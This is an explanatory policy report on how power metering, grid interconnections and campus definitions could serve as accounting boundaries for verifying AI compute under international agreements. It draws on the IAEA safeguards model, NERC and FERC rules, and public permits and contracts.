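# Using grid connections and gigawatt campuses as accounting boundaries for AI compute

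## What an accounting boundary is, and how electricity reaches an AI campus

An accounting boundary is a line around a site at which someone records everything that enters or leaves. Nuclear inspectors have used such boundaries for half a century, and they could also be used in international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Training and running large AI models takes a lot of computing capacity, or "compute", and much of it sits in data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. States that agree to limit or declare their compute have to decide what to count and where each account begins and ends. One option is to draw the boundary where electricity enters a large site and treat the data center building or group of neighboring buildings behind it as a single campus.

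*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Inspectors would have to account for the use of every AI data center they know about and satisfy themselves that nobody has hidden others. An accounting boundary helps only with the first, since inspectors can draw it only around a site they have already found.

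Without an agreed definition of a site, two parties can describe the same machines honestly and still disagree. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), has two data centers in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) treats them as one campus with 1,290 megawatts of computing load. *Colossus 2*, an entry updated in August 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists the second data center separately at 946 megawatts. If a treaty required special inspections at any site above 1,000 megawatts, the company would have one such site on the first count and none on the second.

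### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 1972 template for the necessary agreements, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, is based on a unit called the material balance area. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) requires that someone be able to determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer into or out of the area and, when necessary, the stock inside. The area may be a whole plant, part of one, or a place outside any plant.

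The measuring happens at key measurement points. These are locations where the material appears in a form that people can measure, either as a flow or as a stock: typically the inputs, the outputs and the stores. At the end of each period the operator closes the books:

*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − stock found at the closing count*

If an area starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, its books should show 520 kg. If the closing count finds 519 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for. That does not necessarily mean theft, because every scale and chemical analysis has some error. The operator, the state and the IAEA each test the gap against the combined uncertainty of the measurements. That uncertainty could easily explain the gap if it were 2 kg, but not if it were 100 grams. The IAEA's technical conclusion gives the amount unaccounted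 for in each area over a stated period, with its limits of accuracy.

The choice of boundary therefore determines how much can go missing unnoticed. A 1% measurement error is 1 kg on 100 kg of plutonium but 20 kg on 2,000 kg, well above the 8 kg at which the IAEA can no longer rule out its use in making a nuclear explosive. So the first criterion in the IAEA template ties the size of an area to how accurately the operator can establish its material balance. Two other criteria matter for compute. The agency may merge several areas into one account, even across distinct sites, if its verification needs allow. A state may also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, which is roughly what an AI company would want around its servers.

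All of this depends on inspectors knowing how the plant is designed. Each state has to give the IAEA design information covering the plant's purpose, capacity, layout, flows of material and accounting procedures. For a new plant, it must do this as early as possible before any material arrives. The IAEA uses the information to draw the areas and choose the measurement points. Inspectors then check that the declaration is correct and complete, a process called design information verification. They visit a new plant to confirm that the operator built it as declared, return periodically, and keep the right to return until they have verified that the plant is decommissioned. For a data center campus, the nearest equivalent to the plant drawings would be a diagram of every power line, transformer and generator, which an inspector could compare with the site to look for connections the owner left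 out.

Compute fits this model only in part. An inspector can count chips one by one, like fuel assemblies, but computation is not a conserved substance, so no closing count can establish how much of it a campus has produced or where it went. Electricity is easier to balance because the energy that enters a site either leaves, mostly as heat, or stays in a battery.

### From the transmission line to the chip

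A large campus takes its power from the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity over long distances. High voltage reduces losses, but a chip runs at around one volt, so the site has to lower the voltage in stages. In the typical American path that gentic.news' *Power Infrastructure* describes, power arrives on lines at 115 or 230 kilovolts and passes through a substation, 480-volt building transformers and backup batteries before reaching the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Engineers can put a meter at each stage, and what it measures depends on the stage.

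| Place on the path | What happens there | What a meter there captures |
|---|---|---|
| Point of interconnection | The customer's equipment joins the utility's grid | All power from that grid connection, but none that the site generates and uses itself |
| Substation | Transformers lower the transmission voltage; switchgear divides the power among several lines | Each outgoing line, and so each building or group of buildings |
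| Building transformer | Voltage falls again, to about 480 volts | One building or part of one, often with its cooling |
| Uninterruptible power supply | Batteries or flywheels bridge short failures | Mostly computing equipment |
| Power distribution unit and rack | Power divides among the cabinets | Servers and network equipment, rack by rack |
| Server and chip | Voltage falls to the level the chip needs | A single server or chip, through sensors in the hardware |

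Utilities already meter large customers at or near the point of interconnection in order to bill them. They also have their own reasons to monitor these loads. In *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe rising AI demand as a new challenge for reliable grid operation. Metering further down the path gives more detail, but it requires more instruments, is more intrusive and relies more on equipment that the owner controls. The first group of processors at Colossus 2 numbered about 110,000. At 72 to a rack, a common arrangement for that type, they would fill about 1,500 racks, whereas a substation has perhaps a handful of lines to meter.

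Inspectors can also check meters at different levels against one another. If a substation sends 100 megawatts to a building and the readings inside add up to 90, the missing 10 megawatts are either equipment losses or an undeclared load. An inspector who knows the normal losses can tell which is more likely.

The utility's meter does not record behind-the-meter generation, which is power produced on the customer's own side of the meter, usually by gas turbines on or near the site. This power reaches the servers without passing the point of interconnection. At Colossus 2, for example, SpaceXAI generates power at a former utility plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and sends it to the data center over its own medium-voltage lines, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. An account based only on the grid connection would miss that supply, so the boundary has to include either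 the generators or a meter on the lines that come from them.

Such arrangements are no longer rare. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) cites 177 gigawatts of gas capacity that developers plan to dedicate to data centers. Developers will not build all of it, and some of these plants may also connect to the grid. Still, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, even a data center that starts on its own power will almost always join the grid eventually, which puts a substation near the site.

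A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity. The generator may be hundreds of kilometres away and never physically deliver power to the campus, so the contract alone is weak evidence of what crosses the boundary.

### Power, energy and overhead

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity used by drawing one megawatt for one hour. A campus that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the average American household at about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so that campus would use as much as some 83,000 homes. An agreement that caps megawatts limits how much hardware can run at once, while one that caps megawatt-hours over a year limits only the total, and would allow a very large site to run for a few months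 and then stand idle.

Published megawatt figures usually give a site's capacity, which is the most power it can draw. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption at large AI data centers is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The average power calculated from a campus's utility bill may therefore be a third lower than the capacity on its construction permit, even when both figures are accurate.

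Capacity figures usually give either IT power, which is what servers, storage and network equipment can draw, or facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. In March 2026, Epoch AI put Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that OpenAI uses, at 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. Two buildings were running at the time.

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the energy that the whole site consumes over some period divided by the energy that the IT equipment consumes. For capacities, Epoch AI uses a "peak PUE", the facility's maximum power divided by its maximum IT power. This tends to be slightly higher than the ordinary ratio, since cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's default peak PUE is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The difference matters to anyone who has only a boundary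 meter, because 288 MW of facility power implies 206 MW for computing at a ratio of 1.4 and 240 MW at 1.2.

"Power for computing" is ambiguous. SpaceX's stock-market filing gave about 210 MW of "compute power" for the first 110,000 processors at Colossus 2, while Epoch AI gives 239 MW of IT power. Epoch AI takes SpaceX's figure to cover only the AI servers and adds 14% for other IT equipment, which explains the difference. Applying the default peak PUE of 1.4 brings the facility figure to about 335 MW. A declaration in megawatts could mean any of these three figures unless it defined what was covered. The chips alone draw less than the servers. Epoch AI derives a ratio of 1.74 between IT power and chip power from the specifications of one Nvidia server, the GB200 NVL72, and applies it to servers with other makers' chips. At that ratio and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the chips account for 41%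 to 48% of the site's capacity.

Researchers need a unit of computing as well as a unit of power to compare sites with different chips. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips at a site by each chip's maximum rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, and divides by the H100's rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second. The two Abilene buildings can perform 5.04 × 10²⁰ of these operations per second, or about 255,000 H100e. Because the unit measures peak capacity, it does not show how much of that capacity was used.

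### The largest sites in late 2026

By early December 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is about 11 GW. In this count, a data center is a group of nearby buildings with a common hardware owner or operator, which is one of several definitions in use. The last column below divides Epoch AI's computing estimates by its power estimates.

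| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

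New Carlisle has a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, probably because Amazon deploys its own Trainium chips there. A limit in megawatts would constrain the less efficient site more, and converting power to compute requires knowing which chips a site uses.

Epoch AI expects about 80% of the IT power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Within that margin, Colossus 2 could have between 890 and 1,740 MW, so its lead over New Carlisle is uncertain. Epoch AI also thinks the list covers only 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

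Even a 1% error in the account for Abilene would be about 10,000 H100e, or several thousand of the newest chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing, the kind an agreement would need to oversee, as using thousands of AI chips for several months.

The ranking is also short-lived. In early November, New Carlisle was still first and Colossus 2 stood at 946 MW, among 96 sites totaling 15.1 GW. Campos and Cottier calculated in September 2026, for Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace holds, a threshold that only the world's largest campus meets when an agreement is signed will be half the record within a year.

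## Drawing the line around a campus

An inspector who treats a campus as one unit can set its boundary by its electrical connection, its land, its owner or operator, or the network links between its buildings. On a compact site with one fence, one company and one substation, all four rules produce the same boundary. At the largest sites, they often produce different ones. For example, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses in Abilene, and Colossus 2 gets some of its power from another state.

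### Four rules for where a site ends

Under an electrical rule, everything that draws power through the same substation or point of interconnection belongs to one site. This fits the accounting model well because the utility already has a meter at that boundary. High-voltage lines are also hard to hide. But a company can give each building its own connection, turning one campus into several small sites. A utility can also serve unrelated customers from one substation. A campus that generates all its own power has no point of interconnection, so a rule based on grid connections would not cover it.

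Land parcels are easier for outsiders to use. Property records are often public, fences and roads show up in satellite images, and an inspector's right of access may well end at the property line. But parcels have little to do with computing. A public road can cut a campus in two, a company can buy adjoining plots through different subsidiaries, and an industrial park can put a data center and a cement works on the same plot.

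A rule based on ownership or operation ties each site to a company that can sign a declaration and be held responsible for it. The rule still works when that company spreads its buildings over several parcels and grid connections. It needs a distance limit, since otherwise all of Amazon's data centers worldwide would count as one site. It also has to specify which owner it means, because the land, the building, the chips and the right to use them may belong to four different companies. If only formal title counts, a developer can split a campus into separate sites by setting up a new company for every hall.

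Network links come closest to what an agreement on AI would be meant to limit. Chips can train one model together only if they exchange data fast enough, so two halls joined by a fast link can work as one large computer. But fiber runs underground, and its capacity depends on equipment in locked rooms. An operator could unplug a link before an inspection and restore it afterward. Fiber can also connect data centers hundreds of kilometers apart, and a rule that counted them as one site would make that site too large to inspect on foot.

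### Definitions in use

Epoch AI groups nearby buildings together if they share a hardware owner or operator. It sets no hard distance limit, but its rule of thumb is that the buildings are less than 10 km apart. They need not be networked together, which suits researchers who work from satellite images and permits, because they can measure distances but cannot trace the fiber between buildings.

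An inspector would need a more precise rule than this rule of thumb. If three buildings stand in a row, each 8 km from the next, the outer two are 16 km apart, and the rule does not settle whether all three are one site. The word "or" in the rule causes a similar problem. If buildings A and B have the same operator, and B and C have the same hardware owner, A and C may share neither and still end up in one group.

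Epoch AI also keeps a dataset of GPU clusters, which are large collections of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* is stricter for this dataset, requiring the chips to be on a continuous campus "without significant physical separation". Two halls 8 km apart with the same operator could therefore be one entry in the first dataset and two in the second.

Electricity regulators are writing definitions because large groups of data centers can cut their demand all at once when the grid's voltage is disturbed, which makes the grid harder to keep stable. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) reports that data centers served by the utility Dominion cut their demand by roughly 3.8 GW on July 22, 2026, after a fault on Dominion's system. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces reliability standards for the grid, wants to register the sites that can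 cut demand in this way.

NERC (2026) told a Texas working group that its first draft, from April 2026, covered companies that contributed to a connected load of at least 20 MW, joined the grid at a single point of interconnection at 60 kilovolts (kV) or more, and hosted at least 1 MW of computing. On a strict reading, the draft might not have covered a campus with two separate 15 MW connections.

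After receiving comments, NERC (2026) posted a revision on August 19 with separate registrations for owners and operators. Under the new wording, given in *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a "Computational Load Site" is one or more buildings, structures or installations at a single location. The site must contain mainly information technology infrastructure and take its power through equipment connected to the bulk power system, meaning the high-voltage grid and the plants that feed it. Registration starts at 50 MW of connected load, supplied at 100 kV or more "from one or more points of connection", so adding a second substation does not reduce the load counted for a site. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* summarises a 2025 alert in which NERC took the same approach, saying that a large load could be several facilities at a single site, behind one or more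 points of interconnection.

The definition depends heavily on the words "single location" but sets no distance for them. It also leaves unclear whether neighboring halls owned by different subsidiaries are one site or two. It excludes a campus that runs entirely on its own turbines, with no grid connection. That makes sense in a rule about grid stability, but an agreement on compute would have to cover such a campus. Some of the companion standards would still be useful to an inspector. According to Meier's summary, the drafts require data on how much of a site is IT equipment and what its expected uses are, updated at least every 13 months. They also require recording instruments at the main transformer or common connection point.

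NERC's definition is not yet in force and needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. In its July 16 order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC gave NERC until December 31 to file its standards and definitions. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the proposed rules had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October with the 50 MW and 100 kV thresholds intact. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Brinckman's August timetable put FERC's approval in the first quarter of 2027.

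Other American rules and proposals use different thresholds. In October 2025 the US Energy Department asked FERC to consider reforming how large loads join the transmission system, and proposed a threshold of 20 MW. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, wants to classify loads above 50 MW as large. It would count a large load as computational if IT equipment accounted for at least 25 MW of it, according to Howland (2026), *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*. A Texas law on large loads applies to new or expanded connections above 75 MW unless the utility commission sets another threshold, according to the state's grid operator, ERCOT (2026). That threshold applies to factories as well as data centers, although ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) records a separate definition of "Large Computational Load" that took effect on August 1.

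The first 110,000 processors at Colossus 2 need about 335 MW of facility power, or roughly 3 kilowatts each. The last column uses that figure to convert each threshold into a number of chips, assuming a site exactly at the threshold that contains only similar hardware.

| Rule | Threshold | Other conditions | Approximate chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department proposal, October 2025 | 20 MW | Connects to the transmission system | 6,600 |
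| NERC draft, April 2026 | 20 MW | 60 kV or more, single point of interconnection, at least 1 MW of computing | 6,600 |
| NERC draft, August 2026 | 50 MW | 100 kV or more, mainly IT infrastructure | 16,000 |
| MISO proposal, 2026 | 50 MW | At least 25 MW of IT demand to count as computational | 16,000 |
| Texas law | 75 MW | No voltage or computing test | 25,000 |

A site just below NERC's August threshold could thus hold about 16,000 recent chips, while Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale computing begins in the thousands. Missing such sites is tolerable for NERC's purposes. Brinckman reports that the 50 MW threshold captures 86% of the 79.5 GW of data center load expected by the end of 2027, compared with 80% at 75 MW. But the other 14% is about 11 GW, and a compute agreement that used this threshold would need another way to cover the AI chips at the sites it misses.

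FERC has a separate definition for data centers that connect directly to a power plant. In a December 2025 ruling on PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from New Jersey to Chicago, it used "co-located load" to mean customer load physically connected to a plant's equipment on the plant's side of the point of interconnection. The definition depends only on the electrical connection, regardless of parcels or owners. In this layout, the grid meter records only the net flow. If a 500 MW plant supplies a 300 MW data center and exports the rest, the meter reads 200 MW outward, the same as it would for a 200 MW plant with no data center.

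The rules for such arrangements are changing. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their treatment of large loads, including co-location (Texas RE, *Large Load Development*). Five operators have since submitted reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM plans to study requests from large loads and from generators in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*), which could help an inspector match a campus with the plants built to serve it. But the plans differ between operators, so an international agreement would have no single American definition to adopt.

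### How the choice changes the count

In April 2026 Epoch AI lowered its projection for Prometheus, Meta's campus in Ohio, from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, although nothing at the site had changed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains that the earlier total included five "production" data centers and the first of the site's tent buildings. An industry expert familiar with the project then told Epoch AI that the production buildings were not the ones Meta had retrofitted with 129,000 H100 chips, and that the first tent was not for AI, so Epoch AI removed all six buildings from the total.

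In that revision, Epoch AI removed the buildings because of what was in them, not because of their distance or ownership. NERC's definition covers all kinds of data center computing, so it gives no reason to exclude them. An agreement should decide whether a building is inside the line separately from whether its machines count as AI compute. If it left ordinary data centers outside the line, their owner could later fill them with AI chips that would not be counted.

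The four rules can give very different results for the same campus, as an invented example shows. A company has two data halls on one plot of land. The north hall draws 180 MW through Substation 1. The south hall draws 120 MW, with 30 MW coming through Substation 2 and 90 MW over a private line from a subsidiary's gas plant 8 km away. Substation 1 also feeds a 40 MW data center next door, which another firm owns and runs. Fast fiber connects all three buildings because the company sometimes rents the neighbor's machines.

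| Rule | Inside the line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical connection, one site per substation | North hall and neighbor; south hall separately | Two sites, with 220 MW and 30 MW of grid power |
| Land parcel | Both halls | One site, 300 MW |
| Common owner or operator, within 10 km | Both halls and the gas plant | One site, 300 MW |
| Network links | Both halls and the neighbor | One site, 340 MW |

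If an agreement required inspections of sites above 250 MW, the electrical rule would identify no site to inspect, while each of the other rules would identify one. The electrical rule also counts the south hall as a 30 MW site, which would put it below a 50 MW threshold even though it draws 120 MW.

The land and ownership rules both give the company's true load of 300 MW, but either can fail after a small change. If a public road split the plot between the halls, the land rule would give two sites of 180 and 120 MW. If the company sold the gas plant to an independent producer, the ownership rule would exclude the plant even though it still supplied the campus with 90 MW, and an inspector who read only the grid meters would miss that power. The network rule includes an extra 40 MW of machines that the company does not own, and unplugging one cable would remove them from the total.

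### A procedure for drawing the line

The rules work better in combination. Ownership and distance can settle which buildings belong together, and the electrical layout can settle where to measure them. An inspector could proceed in this order:

1. **Group the buildings.** Start from a known data hall and add every building with computing equipment that the same company controls within 10 km of one already in the group. The company that owns the machines controls the building, even if it holds them through subsidiaries. If several companies keep machines in one building, its operator controls it. Each building then has one home. In the example, the group consists of the two halls.

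2. **Trace the supply.** Map every power line, transformer and generator that can feed the group, and follow each line back to the grid or to a plant. The example has three supplies: the two substations and the private line.

3. **Choose the measurement points.** Measure each supply where it starts to serve the group alone. At Substation 1 that is the outgoing line to the north hall. If there is no meter on that line, measure the whole substation and subtract the neighbor's metered use. The gas plant can stay outside the boundary as long as there is a meter where its private line reaches the campus. A plant that shares a grid connection with the halls, like those in FERC's definition of co-located load, should go inside with a meter of its own.

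4. **Add up all the connections under common control.** Compare only the total with the agreement's threshold.

5. **List the buildings by use.** Keep those without AI hardware inside the line, under a separate entry, and inspect them for conversions.

6. **Record tenants and outside network links.** These do not move the line, but they show who uses the machines and which other sites could join the same training run.

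7. **Date the map and redraw it when the campus changes.** A new building, supply line or owner should trigger a review. When the line moves, report the total under both the old and the new version, so that nobody mistakes a change of definition for a change in hardware.

The sum in the fourth step is simple:

*site total = power from grid connections + power from private lines − power passed on to others*

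For the invented campus, this gives (220 + 30) + 90 − 40 = 300 MW. The number of substations, parcels and subsidiaries does not change the result. If the company had instead built ten 30 MW halls, each with its own connection and shell company, every hall would fall below 50 MW but the total would still be 300 MW.

The figures in the sum have to be simultaneous readings or maximum loads, because adding the connections' rated capacities can overstate how much power the campus can use. Operators often install spare capacity so that one substation can take over when another fails. If both substations in the example could carry 300 MW, their ratings would add up to 600 MW, but the campus could use only 300 MW.

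Measuring distance from the nearest building in the group could also let one company's group stretch over tens of kilometres in a dense data center district. An inspector would then have to divide the group into smaller accounts to learn anything about a single building. Measuring from a fixed center would keep the group compact, but the result would depend on which hall the inspector started from.

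A company that knows the distance limit can still build its next hall just beyond it, at 11 km. Any fixed limit allows this, however long it is. An agreement could remove most of the incentive by also capping each company's total across all its sites, since a hall beyond the limit would still count. Concealed ownership is harder to deal with. If a company hides its control of a hall behind an unrelated firm, the inspector will leave that hall out of the group in the first step, and meter readings will not correct the mistake.

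## Collecting permits, grid filings and power contracts

An inspector needs documents to group buildings by owner and trace their power supply. There are plenty for a large data center, because its developer has to deal with tax authorities, utilities, air regulators, building departments and often investors. None of these bodies keeps records to count compute. A county wants to know a project's taxable value and an air regulator wants to know how much it could pollute, so records of one campus can contain very different numbers even when everyone reports honestly. The records below are listed in roughly the order they appear during an American project.

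### Land and tax agreements

County offices hold property deeds, which anyone can usually read. A deed gives the boundaries of a plot and the name of its buyer, but the buyer is often a new company with an uninformative name. A lease may appear in county records only as a short notice, or not at all. A company can also have "control" of a site before it owns or leases the land. ERCOT (2026) accepts a deed, a lease, a purchase agreement or an option as evidence of control, and an option is only a right to buy or lease the land later.

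Cities and counties often grant tax abatements, which reduce a project's property tax for some years. Elected officials vote on them, so the agreements are usually public. They name the company, describe the site and set a minimum investment with deadlines. Epoch AI used one such agreement when it studied the developer Crusoe's Goodnight data center.

The investment figure is a poor guide to size unless the agreement defines what it covers. In Epoch AI's cost model, one gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works and $26 billion is for servers and networks. A promise to invest $6 billion would suggest 500 MW of IT power if it covered only construction, but about 160 MW if it also covered servers and networks. Developers also have a reason to promise less than they plan to spend, since they can lose the tax break if they miss the minimum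 investment.

### Interconnection requests

A developer that wants grid power sends an interconnection request to the local utility, which involves the grid operator if the load is large. The request gives the location, the power wanted and the planned dates. American grid operators list each proposed power plant in a public queue, but they mostly publish requests from large customers as totals.

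Those totals far exceed what developers will build. ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW of large-load requests in June 2026 and 474 GW by August, over five times the record peak demand on its grid. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) cites experts who think a substantial part of the queue may be speculative or duplicative. A developer can request power for the same project in several places and build wherever it gets a connection first.

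Even a serious request gives the power a site will need after ramping up for years. In August ERCOT had 17 large data center and cryptocurrency projects that needed only final approval to switch on. Their combined peak demand is 6.6 GW, but they will take about five years to reach it. The technical data can also be poor. Developers have to send ERCOT a model of how their site will behave on the grid, and only about 18% of the 290 models ERCOT had reviewed were acceptable the first time.

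Some cities also require a will-serve letter, in which the utility confirms how much power it is prepared to supply. The AI Now Institute's *Oversight*, a set of policy proposals on data centers, cites Phoenix as a weak example of this requirement because the city cannot enforce the letters once a data center is running.

### Air permits and building filings

Gas turbines and diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air permit from a state or local regulator. The permit files are usually public and list the generators and their capacity. According to Epoch AI, the applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

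An air permit lists the capacity a company may install, which can be well above what it runs. Changing a permit takes time, so an applicant has reason to include spare machines and later phases from the start. If a permit covers ten 50 MW turbines and the company keeps two in reserve, the plant can supply 400 MW of the permitted 500 MW. It may produce much less on a mild night when servers are idle. If the company later cancels a phase, the old figure may stay on file.

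A permit also sets an upper limit only if the company complies with it. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that xAI ran 20 unpermitted gas turbines at its first Memphis site, and that they were discovered only because civil society groups commissioned flights.

Estimating a data center's size from its backup generators can give too low a figure. Operators often install enough generators to carry the full load, but Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites. One likely reason is that a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power failure, so the operator may protect only the cooling, storage and network equipment. On-site turbines and batteries can also replace some of the diesel generators.

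Suppose a permit lists 110 diesel generators of 3 MW each, ten of them spares. At a conventional data center, which backs up its full load, the other 100 would support a load of 300 MW. If the operator backs up only a third of the load, the same permit is consistent with a 900 MW campus.

City and county building departments hold construction plans, electrical permits and certificates of occupancy, which can show the number of halls, their floor area and roughly when each was ready. Many departments put the files online, though some withhold detailed drawings for security reasons, and Epoch AI notes that practice varies by locality. Building plans also change, as when Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. A certificate of occupancy shows that people may use the building, but not that the servers have been installed.

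### Utility board papers and state dockets

A city-owned utility's board usually votes in public on large supply contracts and new substations. Its agendas and minutes can include the size of the load, the cost of the equipment and the date service should begin. State commissions regulate investor-owned utilities and keep a docket, or case file, for each request to change rates, approve a special contract or build a major power line.

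Dockets can be the best public evidence of a campus's electrical layout, because a utility that wants to recover the cost of a substation has to explain why it needs one. But the load in a docket is a forecast, and the utility may benefit from a high forecast if it earns a return on what it builds. Utilities commonly redact the customer's name, the price and the month-by-month forecast. Commission staff can read the full version, and other parties to the case often can if they sign a confidentiality agreement.

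Regulatory dockets contain little information about some power deals. The Belfer Center's *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a shift toward special tariffs and power purchase contracts that lack transparency. In most of Texas, large customers buy electricity from competing retailers, and the state utility commission does not approve each contract.

### Power purchase agreements and other supply contracts

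Whether a power contract counts as supply to a particular campus depends on its type.

Under a physical supply agreement with an on-site or neighboring plant, electricity reaches the campus over a private line, so the account should include it.

A retail contract covers electricity that a utility or retailer supplies from the grid. It usually sets the highest demand the supplier must be ready to meet, and sometimes a minimum payment. For example, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff in 2025 that makes large new data centers served by AEP Ohio pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. A bill for 85 MW under such a tariff therefore does not prove that the site used 85 MW.

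A purely financial agreement, often called a virtual power purchase agreement, delivers no electricity to the buyer. The generator sells its output on the local market, and the two companies settle the difference from an agreed price:

*payment to the generator = (agreed price − market price) × megawatt-hours generated*

If the agreed price is $40 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $30, the data center company pays the generator the $10 difference. If the market price rises to $50, the generator pays the company $10. The company usually also receives certificates that let it claim the output as renewable energy.

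Counting a financial power agreement as supply can badly inflate the total. For example, a campus might have a retail contract for 300 MW and a financial agreement with a 500 MW solar farm. The contracts add up to 800 MW, but the campus can draw only 300 MW. The 500 MW figure is also the solar farm's maximum output, not its average. If the farm averages 25% of capacity, it generates as much energy in a year as a plant running constantly at 125 MW.

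Contracted power can also differ from actual use because a company may reserve power for unfinished buildings or sign one agreement for many sites. The delivery point in the contract is therefore more useful to an inspector than the total power contracted. Delivery to the campus's own substation shows power that the campus could receive. The inspector should leave the contract out of the site total if delivery is at a trading hub or at the generator's connection to a distant grid.

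### Federal data and securities filings

FERC requires many wholesale electricity sellers to file public Electric Quarterly Reports that list buyers, prices, quantities and delivery points. These reports could reveal a plant's sale to a utility or retailer that serves a campus. But they leave out retail sales, including the utility's sale to the data center, and most trade within the Texas grid, because FERC does not regulate it. The AI Now Institute wants FERC to require disclosure when a power seller is affiliated with a data center.

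The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes utilities' annual sales by class of customer, such as residential or industrial, without naming individual customers. Its power plant data is more detailed and covers the capacity and output of plants of at least 1 MW, including many that serve a single industrial site. But the survey only covers a plant if the plant or its site is connected to the grid, so it can miss a campus that runs entirely off the grid.

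ARI finds no standard federal or state reporting of data center energy use. Utilities know a site's total load but usually cannot tell how much of it goes to computing and how much to cooling.

Companies that sell shares to the American public also have to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over false statements, which makes these filings more reliable than a press release. Data center landlords sometimes name their tenants in them. In 2025, Applied Digital reported leasing 400 MW of "critical IT load" at a North Dakota campus to the cloud company CoreWeave. That figure is IT power, and the leases covered unfinished buildings.

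Bigger companies often report spending and energy commitments for all their sites together, and they can redact sensitive terms from the contracts they file. Private developers may file nothing. Epoch AI says that AI companies' deals to rent computing capacity are often secret at the level of a single data center, so an inspector may know who owns a site but not who uses its chips.

### The dispute over secrecy

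Developers often ask local officials and utilities to sign nondisclosure agreements before they discuss a project. The AI Now Institute wants the federal government to ban these agreements in proceedings before utilities and regional grid operators. If a ban proves impossible, the institute proposes denying developers that use them preferential electricity rates or access to the connection queue. It also wants local governments to make data centers publish their electricity use every month.

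Companies give commercial reasons for secrecy. Landowners may raise their prices if they learn that a large technology company is buying, and rivals could work out how much capacity a competitor will have and when. A utility may not want one customer to see the price it offered another. Another argument for secrecy is security, since a diagram of which transformer feeds which hall could help a saboteur. Federal rules already let FERC withhold some details of critical electric infrastructure.

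These reasons do not justify all the secrecy. The land-price argument no longer applies once the developer has bought the land. A finished gigawatt campus is visible from orbit, so publishing its owner and peak demand would give an attacker little useful information. Secrecy is easier to justify for prices and wiring diagrams, but an inspector does not need the prices and could study the diagrams under a confidentiality rule.

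ARI proposes, as a compromise, that the EIA collect a breakdown of each data center's power use and that a third party anonymize sensitive data before publication. This would help electricity demand forecasters. Their forecasts for data centers in 2030 range from about 200 to over 1,000 terawatt-hours, and the Belfer Center attributes part of that uncertainty to a lack of transparency. Anonymous figures would be of little use for checking a particular campus, so inspectors under a compute agreement would need the original records.

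### The Texas audit

Texas is trying to make developers disclose more. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT to audit all data centers going through the interconnection process before any of them could proceed. The audit must cover each project's ownership and controlling interests, public subsidies, annual and peak electricity use, on-site generation, water supply and cooling, but the list of required details does not mention chips (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026).

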